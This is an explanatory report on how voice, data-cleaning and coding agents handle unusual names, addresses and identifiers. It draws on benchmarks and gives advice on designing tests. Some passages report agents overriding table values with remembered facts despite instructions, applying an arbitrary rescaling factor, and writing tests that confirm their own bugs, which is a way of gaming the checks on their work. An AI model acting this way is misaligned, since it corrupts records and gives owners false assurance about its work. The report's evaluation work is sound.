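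*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems with callers who had a French accent, keeping the callers' personalities constant. The scenarios came from airline customer service, human resources in healthcare, and IT support. Seven of the systems were cascades, in which one program turns speech into text, a language model writes the answer, and a third program speaks it. With the French accent, the cascades completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and the largest drop was 17 points. The three systems that process speech directly showed no significant loss of accuracy.

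One of those three was GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that lost 11 points in τ-Voice. The studies used different accents and tasks, and the French-accented speech also used a different voice, so they don't show how well the model handles accents in general. A company would have to test an agent with accents like those of its own callers.

*EVA-Bench*, in which most calls begin with an account check, also supports the finding about those checks. Among the seven cascades, those that transcribed names, codes and other key details more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. Systems that got less than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the rest. Seven systems is a small sample, and the ones with better transcription may have been better in other ways. The cascades also often failed to respond when a caller spelled something out,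 which would undermine a spelling routine.

Agents don't seem to take more care with voices they handle poorly. In *Tau-Elicitation*, each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 points lower with its worst caller voice than with its best, but no agent checked more often with its worst one.

### What the benchmarks assume about customers

The account check in τ-Voice comes from an older text benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Sierra, the company behind the benchmarks, says in its post *τ-voice* that voice agents get the same tasks, tools and policy documents as text agents. The shop's policy is to identify customers by email address, or by name and ZIP code. In a sample call in *LifeMem* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the search by name and ZIP code takes a first name ("Omar"), a last name ("Anderson") and a ZIP code ("19031"). When the search fails in an example from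 *CAST* (2026), the agent asks for an email address or the same three details again. The airline's policy is to ask for a first name, a last name and a date of birth.

GPT-4 wrote most of the code that creates the shop's customers, and the researchers edited it lightly. The code combines 30 first names with 30 last names from many countries, which produces customers such as Mei Patel and Sofia Li, but every first and last name is a single word without accents. Every customer lives in one of 20 American cities, and every address has a suite number. This may reflect the model's defaults, although the researchers could also have asked for American data.

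*Tau-Elicitation* is in English and takes its personal names from two American lists, the Social Security Administration's popular baby names and the Census Bureau's frequent surnames. The census list has no hyphens or apostrophes, so O'Brien appears as OBRIEN. Hard names are less common, but some people have them.

The text agent's perfect score shows that *Tau-Elicitation* hardly tests assumptions. If some callers had only one name and the record required two, even an agent that received every letter in writing would have had trouble. The text agent had no trouble, so the voice agents' scores measure how well they hear and correct values that fit the record. Those scores are useful, but an agent could score 100% and still fail every caller with one name, a postcode with letters or an address without a street.

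The scores from *τ-bench* and τ-Voice have the same limitation. If a test did include Sukarno, it would also have to separate the agent's assumptions from the shop's, because the shop's search tool requires a last name. Sukarno could get around this by giving his email address. If he had forgotten it, as Patel had, a good agent would explain the problem and transfer him to a person, which the policy allows when the agent can't handle a request. A poor agent would keep asking for a last name or invent one.

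### Two customers with the same name and ZIP code

The shop's search also treats a name and ZIP code as unique to one person, and returns only the first match. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by giving some customers a namesake in the same ZIP code. When the search returned the namesake, agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations.

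Spelling out the name would not have helped, because both customers spell it the same way. A more careful agent might not have helped either, because if a search returns only one account even when two customers match, the agent can't tell from the result that it needs to ask another question.

Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of search results in a separate set of tasks, such as cancelling a reservation for a named person when two reservations matched. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking which one the user meant. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

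| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Better models have therefore solved the part of the problem that appears in their input, and whoever designs the search has to solve the rest. In the shop benchmark, Zhao and colleagues added a check that asks for the customer's street and returns an account only if the street matches. Agents then completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name, provided that the customer knew the street on file and gave it truthfully. For customers who have moved, or whose address has no street, the shop would need to ask for something else, such as a recent order number.

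## Agents that clean, standardise and merge records

An agent that cleans a shop's old records can change thousands of names before anyone looks at the result. Unlike an agent on the phone, it has no caller to ask which Mei Patel a record belongs to.

### From a suspect value to a merged record

Cleaning usually has four steps. The agent looks for suspect values, such as a blank surname or a birth date in 1890. It chooses a rule for handling them, then changes each value or flags it for a person to check. Finally, it finds records that describe the same person and merges them. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, uses "standardisation" for what programmers also call normalisation, such as turning "7th April 2021" into "20210407". It notes that researchers have fully studied and built relatively few cleaning agents, so much of the evidence comes from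 models that propose corrections without tools.

Suppose an agent removes punctuation from names, puts them in capitals, and merges any two records with the same name and date of birth.

| Record | Name | Date of birth | Name after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ken O'Hara | 4 May 1990 | KEN OHARA |
| 2 | Ken Ohara | 4 May 1990 | KEN OHARA |
| 3 | Abd al-Rahman Aziz | 12 March 1985 | ABD ALRAHMAN AZIZ |
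| 4 | Abdurrahman Aziz | 12 March 1985 | ABDURRAHMAN AZIZ |

The agent's change to Ken O'Hara's name is a silent alteration, because the name was correct before. The change also makes his record look like that of Ken Ohara, a different man, and the agent merges the two. The agent keeps records 3 and 4 as two customers, although they belong to one man whose name somebody once entered in its Turkish spelling.

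People with the same name share a birth date more often than one might expect. If a database has 200 people with the same name, they form 19,900 pairs. Adults born over a span of 55 years have about 20,000 possible birth dates, so on average about one pair will share a birth date by chance. Real records contain even more matches, because offices often enter 1 January for people who don't know their date of birth.

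A less rigid method compares two records field by field, treating each agreement as evidence of a match and each disagreement as evidence against one. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes the standard version, which dates from 1969. Suppose two records of the same person agree on the name 95% of the time, and records of different people agree 0.1% of the time. A disagreement then divides the odds of a match by about 20 (0.999/0.05). But if clerks spell some people's names in several ways, their records might agree only 60% of the time, and a disagreement should divide the odds by just 2.5. A program that uses the 95% figure for everybody counts a different spelling eight times too heavily against these people.

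### Repairs that depend on familiar names

A language model can also use what it knows about the world, which helps with famous things but may not help with ordinary customers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) measured the difference in *Cleaning or Recalling?* with a test called CoRE. They started from three public tables of hospitals, films and beers that researchers use to score cleaning programs. Each table has an uncleaned version and a reference version with the supposedly correct values.

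Yang and colleagues replaced the names with invented ones, made of English words or meaningless syllables, and kept the errors in the same places. They also collected fresh real records and added the same kinds of errors to them. This produced 21 new tables. Eight models then received 20 rows at a time and returned corrections. Four were commercial (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1-Sol) and four were smaller open models (three from the Qwen2.5 family, and Llama 3.1 8B).

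The result was clearest for film years. In 190 rows, the year column listed three consecutive years, such as "2014 2015 2016", and the middle one was correct in 167 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of the years when the films had their real names, but only 18% when the names were made of English words and 13% when they were made of syllables, mostly because it chose the first year. The other commercial models also repaired far fewer years without the real names, 24 to 48 compared with 171 to 176.

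The three years in each cell were the same throughout. Someone who knew nothing about the films could have got 88% right by always choosing the middle year, so the models were probably recalling release dates rather than using the pattern. However, the prompt didn't say which year to choose. A separate test found no sign that the models had memorised the tables' rows, which suggests that they knew the films rather than the benchmark.

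Cleaning studies usually report F1, which combines precision, the share of changes that are right, with recall, the share of errors that the agent repairs:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a table has ten errors and an agent changes eight cells, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. The score is the same whether the other two changes overwrote valid values or replaced one error with another.

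Nearly every error in the hospital table was a character replaced with an x. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repair F1 for names, addresses and other identifying details was 0.88 with real hospitals, 0.50 with names made from words and 0.16 with names made from syllables. Its F1 for finding errors was still 0.73 with the syllable names, so it often found an error but entered the wrong value. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because nobody can work out a missing digit in an invented phone number. But the invented names used only 24 syllables, so 95 of the damaged names had only one possible correction. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of these, while the other commercial models each restored 8 to 12.

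Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family were much better at repairing real hospital names, with F1 rising from 0.22 to 0.55, but their F1 on the invented syllable names stayed between 0.02 and 0.04. Most people in a company's records are as unfamiliar to a model as the invented hospitals, so a model that scores better on a public benchmark may be little better at repairing their names.

Names mattered less when the damaged cell still contained everything the repair needed. In the beer table, some cities had a state attached, as in "San Francisco CA", and seven of the eight models did not do significantly worse with syllable names. Access to the whole table also helped. TabClean, a system that uses a model to write a cleaning program, scored at least 0.96 on every version of the hospital table, because other rows about the same hospital contained the missing values. An agent that can search the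 database should therefore do better than a model that sees 20 rows. CoRE didn't include Claude or Gemini, and it ran the commercial models with little or no reasoning.

### Changing a director to the famous one

A model can also overwrite a value it should keep because the value contradicts a well-known fact. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave well-known films the wrong director in both the uncleaned and reference versions of the data. For example, they listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed. The standard prompt included an instruction to leave correct cells alone, and a second prompt added an instruction to trust the table over the model's own knowledge. The table below shows how many of the 57 directors each commercial model changed to the real one.

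| Model | Standard prompt | Told to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 57 (100%) | 10 (18%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 (98%) | 23 (40%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 (93%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 (68%) | 12 (21%) |

When the film titles were invented, the models sometimes changed the director, but never to the real film's director. They were also much less likely to correct the city of a hospital or brewery, at most 14% of the time under the standard prompt.

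Most people who found Kubrick credited with *Taken* would want it corrected, so the changes under the standard prompt are easy to defend. But a row may be about something less famous with a similar name. When Yang and colleagues changed one vowel in each title, turning *Taken* into *Takun*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the famous title 91% of the time. They didn't test customers' names, but an agent might make the same mistake with a man whose passport says Micheal Jackson and change his name to Michael.

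An instruction to trust the table is easy to add, and it completely stopped GPT-6.1-Sol from changing directors. It barely affected Qwen2.5-14B, which still changed 35 of the 55 directors it knew, down from 38 without the instruction. A company should therefore check that the instruction works on the model it uses.

### Rayyan's wrong dates

A score against a reference version can mislead if the reference is wrong. Rayyan, another public cleaning benchmark, lists 1,000 biomedical articles. Its two versions differ in 948 cells, of which 722 are dates, and Yang and colleagues found that one mechanical conversion explains all 722. The conversion, probably done by a spreadsheet, turns 1/1/13, meaning 1 January 2013, into 1/13/01, which an American would read as 13 January 2001.

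Yang and colleagues matched 44 of the dates they sampled to articles in PubMed, the American database of medical research. The year in the uncleaned date matched PubMed's in 42 cases, while the year in the benchmark's "correct" date differed from PubMed's in 43. The benchmark doesn't document exactly what the dates mean, but changing an article's year from 2013 to 2001 is hard to justify whatever they mean.

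A program can therefore get a good score on Rayyan by damaging dates. TabClean's F1 was 0.71, and 434 of its 461 credited repairs (94%) reproduced the faulty conversion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without examples, scored 0.002. In one cell it replaced "Mar-22" with the journal's identifier, 0003-3022, which matches PubMed, but it got no credit because the reference value is "22-Mar".

*TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against careless changes by attaching a condition to each one. For example, its program can turn 730, 7:30 and 07:30 AM into 07:30 and leave ambiguous times alone. But the system learns the desired format from sample rows that somebody has already corrected, and in Rayyan those rows contain the faulty dates. The conditions only ensured that it applied the wrong rule consistently. A company that gives an agent corrected records as examples should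 first compare some of them with an outside source, because the same program may clean every later batch.

### Cleaning without a reference

Most companies have no reference version of their data. In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, Fadlallah (2026) tested seven configurations on credit, health and radiation records. Each configuration ran three times on every original table and three times on copies with 30 to 33 added errors and five unusual but valid values, making 126 runs. One configuration was an ordinary profiling program, which counted missing values, looked for duplicates, and checked types and ranges. The other six used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The table shows how well each configuration found the added errors.

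| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling program, no language model | 0.687 | 0.484 | 0.561 |
| Model with column descriptions and sample rows | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Model with a profile of the data | 0.727 | 0.200 | 0.307 |
| The same, plus checks in Python | 0.884 | 0.267 | 0.402 |
| The same, plus background documents | 0.928 | 0.277 | 0.407 |
| The same, plus ranking of those documents | 0.804 | 0.264 | 0.376 |
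| The same, plus a policy of cautious repair | 0.885 | 0.302 | 0.421 |

The profiling program found the most errors, though it missed about half. The model reported far fewer, probably in part because it saw at most ten sample records. The errors it did report were usually real, provided it had at least a profile to work from. A stronger agent could write and run the profiling program itself, and these results suggest that it should do so first.

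Errors were much easier to find than to repair. Six of the seven configurations never proposed the right value for an error that needed repair, and the seventh did so 2.8% of the time. The profiling program also tried to repair valid values. Of its repairs, 6.4% affected cells that it should have left alone or passed to a person, and another 16.7% matched none of the planted cases.

The cautious configuration made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, but it also made no repairs. The results don't show that its policy improved safety, because the configuration without that policy made no unsafe or unnecessary changes either. Its average run took 77 seconds and used about 12,900 tokens, while the profiling program took about a tenth of a second on the original tables.

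Older agents had the same trouble with repairs. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) gave four models a Python shell and tables with planted errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that some landlocked countries had suspiciously high fish consumption. It then multiplied the high values by 0.3, a number with no basis in the data. Its list of countries included Uganda, which is landlocked but has a large fishing industry on Lake Victoria, so the rule would also have shrunk a genuine high figure. In a table of hotel bookings, most of the missing nationalities should have been Portuguese, but the models nearly always filled them in as "Other". The agents' goal was to improve a prediction program's score, which gave them little reason to keep individual records accurate.

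### Matching names across spellings and scripts

Language models are often better than older programs at deciding whether two names belong to the same person. Much of the evidence comes from sanctions lists, which name people and companies that banks are barred from dealing with. Banks have long used fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are. The Federal Reserve paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) found that language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches.

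Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, using samples from 755,540 pairs of records that analysts had mostly judged by hand. A rule-based program gave two men called Khalid Mehmood a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although they had different fathers and different national ID numbers. The program wrongly matched 14.1% of all pairs, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. Its F1 score was 0.913, compared with 0.990 for GPT-4o.

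Those scores look less impressive beside the 0.870 that a program would get by always answering "same", since most of the pairs match. Only 3.8% of pairs have one name in the Latin alphabet and the other in a different script, so a model could do badly on all of these and still get a high score. The language models' errors were concentrated on such pairs, and on small slips such as a date one day out.

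*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) tested how script affects name matching. The researchers took 601 people, each with a main name and an alias, birth name or pseudonym, and asked models in Marathi whether the two names belonged to the same person. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari, the script that Marathi uses. It almost never matched the names of two different people in either script.

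Aliases are hard to recognise, which explains the low score even in Latin letters. Much of the remaining gap came from the model's threshold for accepting a pair as a match. When Gopal and colleagues lowered that threshold, the model's accuracy on Devanagari names, averaged over true and false pairs, rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. Gemma-2-2b had the opposite bias and accepted about three quarters of the false pairs. All five models in the study are small or medium-sized, and leading models may do much better. A company that uses a small model to save money should set the threshold separately for each script.

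When a search selects the possible matches that a language model will judge, the model can't identify a match that the search missed. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created 12,200 imaginary customers of a Turkish bank, including 1,200 based on people from the British and EU sanctions lists. Fuzzy matching first searched the lists for each customer, and language models then judged the possible matches. The search found every exact name but only 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a search that compares numerical representations of names raised this to 74%.

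Three open models then cut the number of innocent customers who needed further investigation from 24.4 per 1,000 under a simple date rule to between 0.6 and 16.9. But they also dismissed 1.6 to 2.2% of the listed people, whom a correct date rule would have kept. Huyut's planned safety test at first seemed to show the models were safe enough, because a bug had given 21 customers the wrong birth dates. One model treated small date differences as proof of a different person, although its instructions said not to. Another made most of its mistakes on names, treating reordered or mistyped ones as different. Huyut suggests having an ordinary program compare the dates and a model judge only the names.

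Training on local names can help a lot. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (2026), Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil describe a system they built for Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company. They trained a small model to split names into first, middle and last, and then to match them. It reached 99.02% accuracy on 50,000 real pairs, while GPT-4o reached 85.4%. They note that India has no single standard for which part of a name is which, so the three fields were useful for training even though they don't fit everyone's name.

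Dream11 stopped reviewing doubtful matches by hand and saves over $500,000 a year. Its matching model still misses 1.1% of true matches, and those users have to contact customer service. Chourasia and colleagues list Vipin and Bipin as similar-sounding names that belong to different people, but Bipin is the usual Bengali form of Vipin, so one man could have both names in his records.

Better name matching doesn't help identify people who don't have a name yet. *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records* describes how clinics in Laos enter placeholder names such as "Eanoi" for babies. To match these children's records, a program needs other information, such as the mother's record.

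### Flagging, keeping the original and undoing changes

An agent that is unsure about a match can leave the decision to a person. *Mainzelliste*, a program that links patient records, gives each pair a similarity score and uses two thresholds. It matches pairs that score above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one separate, and sends the rest to an authorised member of staff. If 2% of 100,000 records are doubtful and each takes two minutes to review, the work takes about 67 hours. If the queue is too long, reviewers may approve matches without checking them.

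OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a way to shorten the review queue. One model judges each possible match, another looks for reasons to distrust that judgement, and a person decides when the two disagree. This misses any case in which both models make the same mistake. For sanctions alerts, Huyut recommends that staff review a sample of the matches a model has dismissed, because the dangerous errors are among them.

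Flags also don't help when the agent is confidently wrong, as the models were about film directors. The shop should therefore keep the original value and let the agent normalise only a copy. The extra storage costs almost nothing. It is harder to make sure every program uses the right version, so that a parcel label doesn't say KEN OHARA. Old values can also be sensitive. Somebody who changed their name to escape a violent partner may not want the shop's staff to see their old name, so the shop should restrict access to it and delete it when nobody needs it.

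To make changes reversible, the shop needs a log of each record's number, the column, the old and new values, and the rule the agent applied. If the punctuation rule turns out to be a mistake, the shop can then undo all its effects at once. All 72 reversible cleaning scripts in Fadlallah's study ran successfully, which is encouraging, but a shop should also practise restoring the old values before it needs to.

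A merge is harder to undo than an edit. If the agent combines the two Kens' records and both men keep ordering for six months, restoring the old records won't show who placed each new order. It is safer to keep both records and link them with a shared customer number, with each order still attached to the record it came through. Removing the link then separates the two men again. The shop has to search two records instead of one. It still can't recall a merged list that it has already sent to another company, and wrong matches of this kind have led to lawsuits.

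An agent can avoid some of this work by showing the owner a list of proposed changes before making any. The list should start with the rarest kinds of change, since a random sample of ten names out of 100,000 probably won't contain an apostrophe. An owner who sees "Ken O'Hara → KEN OHARA" at the top has a good chance of stopping the rule before the agent applies it.

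## How to test agents for these assumptions

Coding agents usually test their own code before reporting that it works. Those tests tend to miss false assumptions, because the same model often writes the rule, the test and the sample customer data.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Suppose an agent has built a shop's sign-up form with a required surname, and the owner asks it to add tests. It is likely to write one that leaves the surname blank and checks that the form shows an error. The test will pass, even though the form is wrong to require a surname. If an agent later makes the surname optional, the test will fail, and the agent may put the requirement back.

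Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's faulty code affects the tests it writes. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write short Python programs, and kept those that ran but gave wrong answers, leaving out the most obvious faults. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone.

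Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when the prompt made it check its first attempt, but they still caught fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was at least 95% whether or not the model had written the code first, so a team that looks only at coverage wouldn't notice the difference in faults caught. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the answers the tests expected.

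In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models from 2025 write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs and for the corrected version of each. When the models saw the buggy version, 3.84% of their tests required the buggy behaviour, compared with 0.46% when they saw the corrected one. Only 2.98% of the tests written from the buggy version exposed the bug, compared with 8.51% of those written from the corrected one. The models that wrote the most useful tests for correct code also wrote the most misleading ones for buggy code, so a better model may not solve this problem.

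Hiding the code while the model wrote tests helped it catch more bugs. When the model first described what the method should do, then wrote tests from that description alone, it caught the bug in an average of 73 methods instead of 45. When the prompt included both the description and the code, the average was only 52.

A team can copy this by having a separate agent write the tests from the request. But the required surname probably originated in the request, which didn't mention people with one name, and a second agent reading the same request may well make the same assumption. Even the better tests in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues missed three in four faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that describing the intended behaviour improves model-written tests, but that people still have to check the expected results. For names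 and addresses, somebody should also supply the test values.

### Sample customers who are too alike

If nobody supplies test values, the agent invents customers, who are likely to resemble Jane Smith. *Social Physics* (2026) describes the lack of variety in model-made data as a persistent problem. When Paglieri, Cross and colleagues told a model to "generate diverse personas" in *Persona Generators* (2026), the results still clustered around stereotypes. They had more success with a program that first sets how the imaginary people should differ and then has a model fill in each one. They measured opinions and personality traits, so this is only indirect evidence about names.

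Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain that models favour generic details, so when they built *Privasis*, a collection of 1.4 million invented records, they started each person with a first name from a US Social Security list. That adds variety, but the Social Security Administration removes hyphens and spaces from the names and leaves out any that fewer than five babies received in a year.

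A test sample with realistic proportions can miss rare customers. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes personas based on census and name-frequency data, which are a good source of ordinary customers. But if one person in 500 has a single name, a random sample of 100 customers has an 82% chance of including no one with a single name. Paglieri and colleagues argue that tests should cover the whole range of people instead of matching the averages, because rare users often cause the failures that matter. The falsehoods lists help because each item points to a group of people or values that a sample will probably miss.

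### From a list item to a test

A tester can check each assumption with three values: a counterexample, an ordinary control as similar to it as possible, and a value that really is wrong.

| Assumption | Counterexample | Control | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a surname | Sukarno | Budi Santoso | A blank name |
| Names contain only letters, spaces, hyphens and apostrophes | Marcel·la Puig | Marta Puig | marta@example.com |
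| A ZIP code is a number | 02108 (Boston) | 60601 (Chicago) | 0210 |
| Every day lasts 24 hours | A shift from 22:00 to 6:00 in New York on the night of 31 October 2026 | The same shift a week later | A shift on 30 February |

For testing the single name Sukarno, Budi Santoso is a better control than Jane Smith because it is also an Indonesian name. If a form accepts Budi Santoso but rejects Sukarno, the missing surname is almost certainly the reason. The Catalan name Marcel·la is spelled with a dot in the middle, so a form that has been fixed to accept O'Brien may still reject it.

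The tester then writes a task that doesn't mention any of this, such as "Add a sign-up page to our shop. We deliver to Indonesia, Spain and the United States." The agent works in a fresh copy of the project with its usual tools and instruction file, and never sees the test values.

A fixed script may not be able to fill in the form the agent builds, because one run may produce two name fields and the next only one. A second agent can fill it in through the browser instead, but it needs a firm rule to enter only what is true. Otherwise it may enter "Sukarno Sukarno" to satisfy a required surname field, and the test will wrongly pass.

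The tester should also read the stored value from the database. The page may say "Thank you, Marcel·la!" while the name column contains "Marcella".

### Four questions about each assumption

A failed sign-up shows that the agent held the assumption, but not whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Four separate tests can help distinguish these two causes.

| Question | Test for people with one name |
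|---|---|
| Can the agent state the exception? | Ask whether everyone has a surname |
| Can it spot the fault in existing code? | Ask it to review a form that requires one |
| Does it avoid the fault unprompted? | Ask it to build a sign-up form |
| Can it handle a live case? | Have Sukarno ask it to open an account, with a tool that requires a last name |

Each test needs a new conversation, because asking an agent about surnames before it builds a form would give away the answer. The review test also needs some forms without the fault, because otherwise an agent that criticizes every form would get full marks.

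An agent that can't state the exception needs to be told it. One that can state it but still builds the faulty form needs a rule in the project's instruction file. If an agent builds good forms but fails the review test, the team should have it write new forms but not rely on it to check old ones. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* suggests this last pattern is common. It reports that leading models with near-perfect scores for writing code struggle to find and fix subtle bugs.

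In the live case, the agent can't change the tool, so it should pass the test if it transfers Sukarno to a staff member or follows a documented rule for people with one name.

### Counting the errors

Four measures cover most of what can go wrong with a value. The false rejection rate is the share of valid values that the agent or its program refuses. The silent alteration rate is the share of valid values that it stores in a changed form without telling anyone. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong values that it stores. The asking rate is the share of cases where the agent asks about the value or escalates the case to a person.

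The figures in this table are invented. They describe a test of an agent that registers customers by chat. The test ends each conversation as soon as the agent asks about a value or escalates.

| Kind of value | Cases | Stored as given | Silently altered | Refused | Asked or escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 100 | 52 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| Ordinary controls | 100 | 95 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
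| Wrong values | 50 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 8 |

The false rejection rate is 24% (24/100) for counterexamples and 1% for controls. The 23-point difference is the best estimate of how much the false assumptions add to the agent's ordinary unreliability. The silent alteration rate is 14% for counterexamples and 1% for controls, and the false acceptance rate is 12% (6/50). The agent asks about 10% of counterexamples, 3% of controls and 16% of wrong values.

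A single overall rate would hide most of this difference. If one customer in 50 has details like the counterexamples, the shop will turn away 0.02 × 24% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.5%, of its valid customers. Customers with unusual details are 24 times as likely as the others to be turned away, but the overall rate still looks tolerable.

No single measure is enough, because an agent can get a perfect score on any of them by behaving badly. It can avoid false rejections by accepting everything and false acceptances by refusing everything. If it asks about every value, it will have no errors in the table, but its users will soon stop reading the questions. A fuller test would have the customer answer the questions and then check what the agent stored, because the final record is a better way to judge asking.

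### How many clean runs are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 such trials and 1% after 300, so a claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time needs about 300 trials without a failure. The approximation is a little high for small samples, giving 30% after ten trials when the exact bound is 26%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

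The trials must be independent, which is easy to get wrong with coding agents. If a tester enters 300 one-word names into a form the agent built and the form accepts them all, that is strong evidence about the form but only one trial of the agent, which might require a surname in the next form it builds. To test the agent 300 times, the tester needs 300 forms, preferably built from different requests, because 300 runs of one request only show what the agent does with that request.

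Building 300 forms costs money, but the same forms can be used to test every assumption on the list, since entering another name takes a few seconds. A tester can also start with ten forms, which are usually enough to catch a common fault. An agent that fails 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing all ten trials. The larger test is worth paying for once the agent has passed the small one.

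### Telling a name's effect from chance

Testers who compare many names will nearly always find one with poor results. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of registering any name correctly, and a tester tries 20 names ten times each. There is a 77% chance that the agent will fail three or more times on at least one name. A tester who reports only the worst name could wrongly conclude that the agent treats people with that name unfairly.

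Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity or Prompt Noise?* that raw differences can badly mislead, even in a huge study. They ran 30.73 million Python programs that seven models had written for 542 fixed tasks. Before each task, the prompt assigned the model a persona with one of 20 gender labels, 112 countries or 234 occupations. The personas were irrelevant to the tasks, so ideally they would not have changed the code.

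Eren and colleagues found that differences between countries were the largest in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task set on their main measure of how the code was written. But each country had fewer programs, and averages from smaller samples vary more by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the results among the personas within each task 1,000 times, which shows how much the averages differ when the persona has no effect. The typical difference between countries was no larger than in the shuffled data.

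Occupation had an effect in 10 of the 14 combinations, but it was tiny, typically 0.14 points on a 100-point scale. Occupation also had no consistent effect on whether the code worked. Gender also appeared to have an effect, but this could have come from the particular nouns in the prompts.

Eren and colleagues conclude that a causal test has to combine every identity with every wording and repeat each combination. Ten names, five wordings and six repeats would make 300 conversations. The tester can then shuffle the names within each wording and see whether Sukarno still stands out.

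Conversations need repeated testing more than finished forms do. A form that rejects the name O'Brien will do so every time, and a tester can find the rule against apostrophes in the code. But whether an agent builds such a form varies by chance and with the wording of the request.

### Is it fair to test what nobody asked for?

An agent's maker could object that a test is unfair because the request never mentioned people with one name. Benchmark designers take this objection seriously. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. One of the main faults was that hidden tests enforced requirements that were missing from the prompt and "not reasonably inferable". An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, in some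 cases because the tests demanded the exact class names the original programmer chose.

OpenAI doesn't count every gap in a prompt as a fault, because an agent can often fill one by studying the nearby code. If the prompt doesn't mention customers with only one name, a test that requires the agent to handle them is easier to defend than a test that requires an arbitrary class name the prompt never gives. Anyone who knows that a shop delivers to Indonesia can work out that some customers will have only one name, whereas nobody can deduce the class name.

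The tester can measure how much this matters by running two versions of the task, one that lists the countries and one that doesn't. It is hard to excuse an agent that fails when the countries are listed. A failure when they aren't is better evidence of the agent's defaults, and the tester should report it as that. In either version, an agent that requires a surname but tells the owner who won't be able to sign up should get some credit.

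The objection also matters less to a shop owner than to people who rank agents. If 40% of the forms an agent builds reject the name Sukarno, the owner needs to know, whether or not the agent is at fault.

### Famous examples and disputed values

McKenzie's list is almost certainly in models' training data, so an agent may recognise a test that uses its best-known examples. Other benchmarks have this problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of that benchmark's tasks. In *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models*, Qureshi and Jiang (2025) asked two older models, GPT-4o and StarCoder, to write tests that reproduced known bugs. The models' success fell by more than 60% when the researchers renamed the methods involved.

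It's fine for an agent to know the lists if that helps it build better forms, but it may have learned only the examples. A tester can check by using new values with the same property, such as Marcel·la instead of O'Brien, and by putting them in less obvious places, such as a supplier database or a library card. Keeping the values private also helps, because a published test will probably end up in the next model's training data.

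Somebody also has to decide which values are valid. The postal service can decide for a postcode, and the government that sets the clocks can decide for a UTC offset. The best authority on a name is usually the person who has it, unless the form needs the name on a passport. The tester should record the authority for each value and ideally get the values from people who know them firsthand, as *Terminal-Bench-LILT* did with native speakers.

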